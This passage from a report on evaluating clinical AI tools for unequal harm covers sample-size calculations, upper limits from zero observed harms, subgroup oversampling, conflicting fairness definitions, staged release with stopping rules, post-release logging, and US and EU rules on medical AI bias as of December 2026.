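Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 138.3, so the test needs 139 ill patients in each group. If 10% of patients have the illness, the clinic has to examine about 1,390 people per group to find them. A less sensitive tool, with a sensitivity of 60%, needs 369 ill patients in each group for the same margin.

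A clinic could save work by recruiting people who already have a diagnosis, for example from a memory clinic. But their illness is often more advanced than that of undiagnosed patients, so the tool may look more sensitive than it is. The diagnoses also need checking in every group, because errors in them would distort the tool's measured accuracy.

Comparing two groups takes more patients than describing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity, a developer needs about 200 ill patients in each group. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% takes nearly 700 per group. Running many comparisons also makes it more likely that one will look statistically significant by chance. Ten independent comparisons with no real differences have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result, so a single unexpected gap is a reason to collect more data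 before drawing conclusions.

### What zero harmful events prove

If a tool harms a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients with no harmful event | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
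| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AMIE's 100 conversations in Boston without a safety stop belong in the third row. Suppose a similar study recorded no harm among 100 patients, eight of whom spoke Vietnamese. The study's overall upper limit of 3% on the harm rate would be of little use to a clinic judging the risk to Vietnamese speakers, for whom the true rate could be as high as 31%.

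The formula is also valid only if someone would have noticed any harm. If nobody on the review team reads Vietnamese, a count of zero is very weak evidence that Vietnamese-speaking patients weren't harmed.

### When a group is too small

**Oversampling** in a test, unlike in training, means recruiting more real people from a small group than its share of the clinic's patients would supply. If 5% of a clinic's patients speak Vietnamese, a random sample of 1,390 would include about 70 of them, and about seven of those 70 would have an illness that affects 10% of patients. Recruiting Vietnamese speakers separately solves this shortage. Ekstrom also proposes oversampling visits in several languages or with an interpreter.

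The developer then has to weight the groups by their real size when calculating overall sensitivity. Suppose half the ill patients in the test speak Vietnamese, and the tool's sensitivity is 60% for them and 90% for everyone else. The plain average is 75%. If Vietnamese speakers make up only 5% of the clinic's ill patients, the correct overall figure is 88.5%. Neither figure shows the 60% sensitivity for Vietnamese speakers, so the developer should publish that as well.

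**Pooling clinics.** Ten clinics with 14 ill patients each have 140 in total, but patients at the same clinic share microphones, staff and record-keeping habits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of ill patients per clinic and r measures how alike patients at the same clinic are. If r is 0.05, the 140 patients provide about as much information as 85 unrelated ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 6.4. The clinics should also check errors at each clinic, because the tool can fail at one even when the pooled result is good.

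Tests with simulated patients can reveal obvious failures, but they cannot set an upper limit on harm to real people. If a thousand simulated interviews produce no serious errors, the serious error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for that simulator. A developer who reports such results should say which model played the patient, what impairments it imitated, who checked it and which problems it left out.

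If the group is still too small, the clinic should record the result as unknown, not as a pass. It can offer the tool to that group with a clinician watching and count those interviews toward the test.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal harm

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a tool classifies correctly, treats every error alike. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill:

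| | Fluent in English | Limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |

If the illness is a heart attack, the tool is far more dangerous for patients with limited English, though its accuracy is the same.

Even when a tool is equally sensitive for every group, the cases it misses can also harm some groups more than others. A patient with a regular doctor may return in a week, and the doctor may find what the tool missed. Someone with no doctor and no paid time off may not return until she collapses. The clinic should therefore follow up missed cases and record what happened to the patients.

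### Why fairness measures conflict

Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair prediction. One requires equal sensitivity and specificity in every group. Another requires that the same share of flagged people be ill in every group. A third requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. When illness rates differ between groups, a tool that makes errors generally cannot meet all three.

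Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group with 20% ill | Group with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 180 of 200 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 69% | 50% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 26% | 18% |

The tool meets the first definition and fails the other two. To raise the 50% to 69% without missing more ill people, it could flag only 40 healthy people in the group with less illness. Its specificity would then be about 96% in that group and 90% in the other, so it would no longer meet the first definition. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the illness rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

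The choice should follow from the harm the clinic named at the start. For chest pain, a missed case can kill, so equal sensitivity matters most. If a flag leads to a year's wait for a memory clinic, the share of flagged people who are ill should count for more, because false alarms also delay everyone else in the queue. For a program with limited places, such as extra nursing, patients with the same score should have the same need. Before accepting any trade-off, a developer should check that the difference in illness rates between groups is real and not the result of missed diagnoses.

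### Releasing the tool in stages

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The tool runs on real cases, but nobody acts on its advice | Reviewers find errors within the limit in each group |
| Supervised | A clinician watches each use and can step in | No more than 3 serious errors in 100 interviews per group |
| Limited | Groups that passed use the tool alone, and staff check every summary the same day | No more than 9 serious errors in 300 interviews per group |
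| Routine | Staff check a random sample from each group | Monitoring continues as long as the tool is in use |

A silent stage works for prediction models and scribes, but a conversational diagnostic tool cannot run silently because it has to ask the patient questions. Volunteers from each patient group can test it with invented symptoms instead.

A tool can be at different stages of release for different patient groups. It might be in routine use in English, limited use in Spanish and supervised use in Vietnamese. If a clinic takes two years to see 100 Vietnamese speakers who need the tool, supervision lasts two years, unless the clinic pools its results with other clinics.

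The stopping rule should account for chance. Suppose the clinic restricts the tool at the fourth serious error in 100 interviews. If the true error rate is 1%, the clinic will restrict a good tool about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the rule will catch the problem about 74% of the time, and the clinic can check again over the next 100 interviews. Restricting at the second error would catch more bad tools but also restrict about a quarter of those with a true rate of 1%. A death or serious injury should stop the tool at once, whatever the count.

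Restricting a tool for one group can replace an accuracy gap with an access gap. For example, Vietnamese speakers who lose the tool might wait three days for an interpreter while everyone else gets help in an hour. The plan should name the human alternative and the longest acceptable wait for it. A new version of the model or speech recognizer should go back to the supervised stage.

### What to log after release

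| Log for each group | What to count | How a low number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | People who started and did not finish, and the question at which they stopped | It leaves out people who never started |
| Handovers | Transfers to staff, with the reason and the wait | The tool may be failing to recognize emergencies |
| Corrections | Changes that patients and clinicians make to summaries or advice | Perhaps nobody who speaks the language checked |
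| Missed diagnoses | Serious illness found within 30 days of reassuring advice | Patients may have gone elsewhere, or nowhere |
| Complaints | Complaints, and the language of each | The form may exist only in English |

Missed diagnoses take the most work to find. Staff should look for later emergency visits and also call a random sample of patients who got a reassuring result from the tool. If they reach 200 patients in one group and find no missed illness, the true rate of missed illness in that group could still be about 1.5%.

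WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, shows the value of logging corrections. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the decisions not to approve. These figures became public through government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. A clinic should split its own correction figures by language, cognitive status and income.

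### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557, decision tools | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | In force, with uncertain enforcement |
| US Section 1557, machine translation | Have a qualified person review important text | In force, with uncertain enforcement |
| US certification of record software | Give users facts about predictive tools | Ends December 28, 2026 |
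| US medical device law | Show that a device is safe and effective | In force, but exempts many decision tools |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Check data for bias, among other duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). National origin includes a group's linguistic characteristics, and dementia can count as a disability. Income is not covered, so if a model drops a scan because a patient is homeless, the rule applies only if the patient's race, age or another protected trait is also involved.

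The general ban on discrimination has applied to decision tools since July 2024. Since May 1, 2025, health care providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. But a speech recognizer that fails on Vietnamese accents may not use national origin as an input, so only the general ban would clearly apply to it.

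HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains how the federal health department would judge a provider's efforts. The letter suggests, but does not require, asking vendors about inputs, checking whether a tool's output changes with a protected trait, auditing real use and letting staff override the tool. The office would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. This is reasonable, but the clinics many low-income patients rely on may therefore face the weakest expectations. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, adds that the office does not say how often to test and that the rule excludes tools for scheduling, staffing and automated coding.

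**Translation.** Under the language rules in the eCFR, providers must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation. A qualified human translator must review machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. Nobody can review a live translation before the patient hears it, so using a translation app for important conversations is hard to reconcile with the review requirement.

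A federal court struck down part of the Section 1557 regulations in October 2025, but the ruling did not concern decision tools or translation. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* describes the provisions struck down as those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The regulations' practical weakness is enforcement. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that a reorganization and the removal of online compliance materials had made HHS's intentions unclear. *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare*, from the national medical interpreting council NCIHC, asked the government to reopen closed regional civil rights offices. There appears to be no published case in which HHS penalized a hospital under the decision-tool rule.

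### Losing the federal model card

Since January 2025, makers of certified EHR software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers. These "model cards" cover who funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its validation and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they also show whether a tool uses demographic data or social factors that affect health.

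ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 final rule, ends this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from Congress's audit office, gives December 28, 2026 as the main effective date. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that certification will also no longer require developers to review their tools' risks, including whether performance drifts over time.

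ONC, the federal health technology office, argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost discouraged investment. Healthcare Dive quotes ONC as saying it had "no publicly available evidence" of a benefit to patient care. That is a fair point, but the rule is less than two years old, which is too short a time for much evidence to appear. The California Attorney General (2026) objected to the change, as did most commenters, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools. A purchasing committee has time to read about training data that a doctor on a night shift lacks.

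The change also weakens Section 1557 indirectly. The civil rights office considers what information a provider had about a tool, including what the developer supplied. Without model cards, a hospital may have less warning of bias and a better excuse for missing it. A hospital can avoid this by asking the vendor for the information a model card would have contained.

### Medical device law and the EU

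The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or gives patients a diagnosis directly. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that widened the range of tools for professionals that it does not review. A conversational diagnostic tool for patients is therefore more likely to need FDA review than a risk score inside the EHR, although much depends on what the maker says the tool is for.

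The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and for missing groups. An amendment postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as emergency triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval, a category that has included many medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

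### How many hospitals test for bias

The best-known US figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test. The survey predates most clinical use of LLMs. Hospitals also reported on their own practice, so "checked for bias" could mean anything from a full subgroup test to a look at results by sex.

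Shared standards can make such checks more consistent. STANDING Together, an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients, published 29 recommendations in 2024 for people who document or use health datasets. The group asks dataset owners to describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, and developers to identify groups at risk and report performance for them. The dataset descriptions would let developers see that a dataset has no interpreter visits before they train a model on it. However, the recommendations are voluntary, and documenting a gap in the data does not fill it.

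A purchase contract can make some of this binding. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in the contract and again with every update. For these three groups, a clinic should also ask for sensitivity and specificity by language, cognitive status and income, with the number of ill patients used to calculate each figure. The contract should give the clinic access to its own logs, notice before the model changes, and the right to switch the tool off for one group while keeping it for the others.
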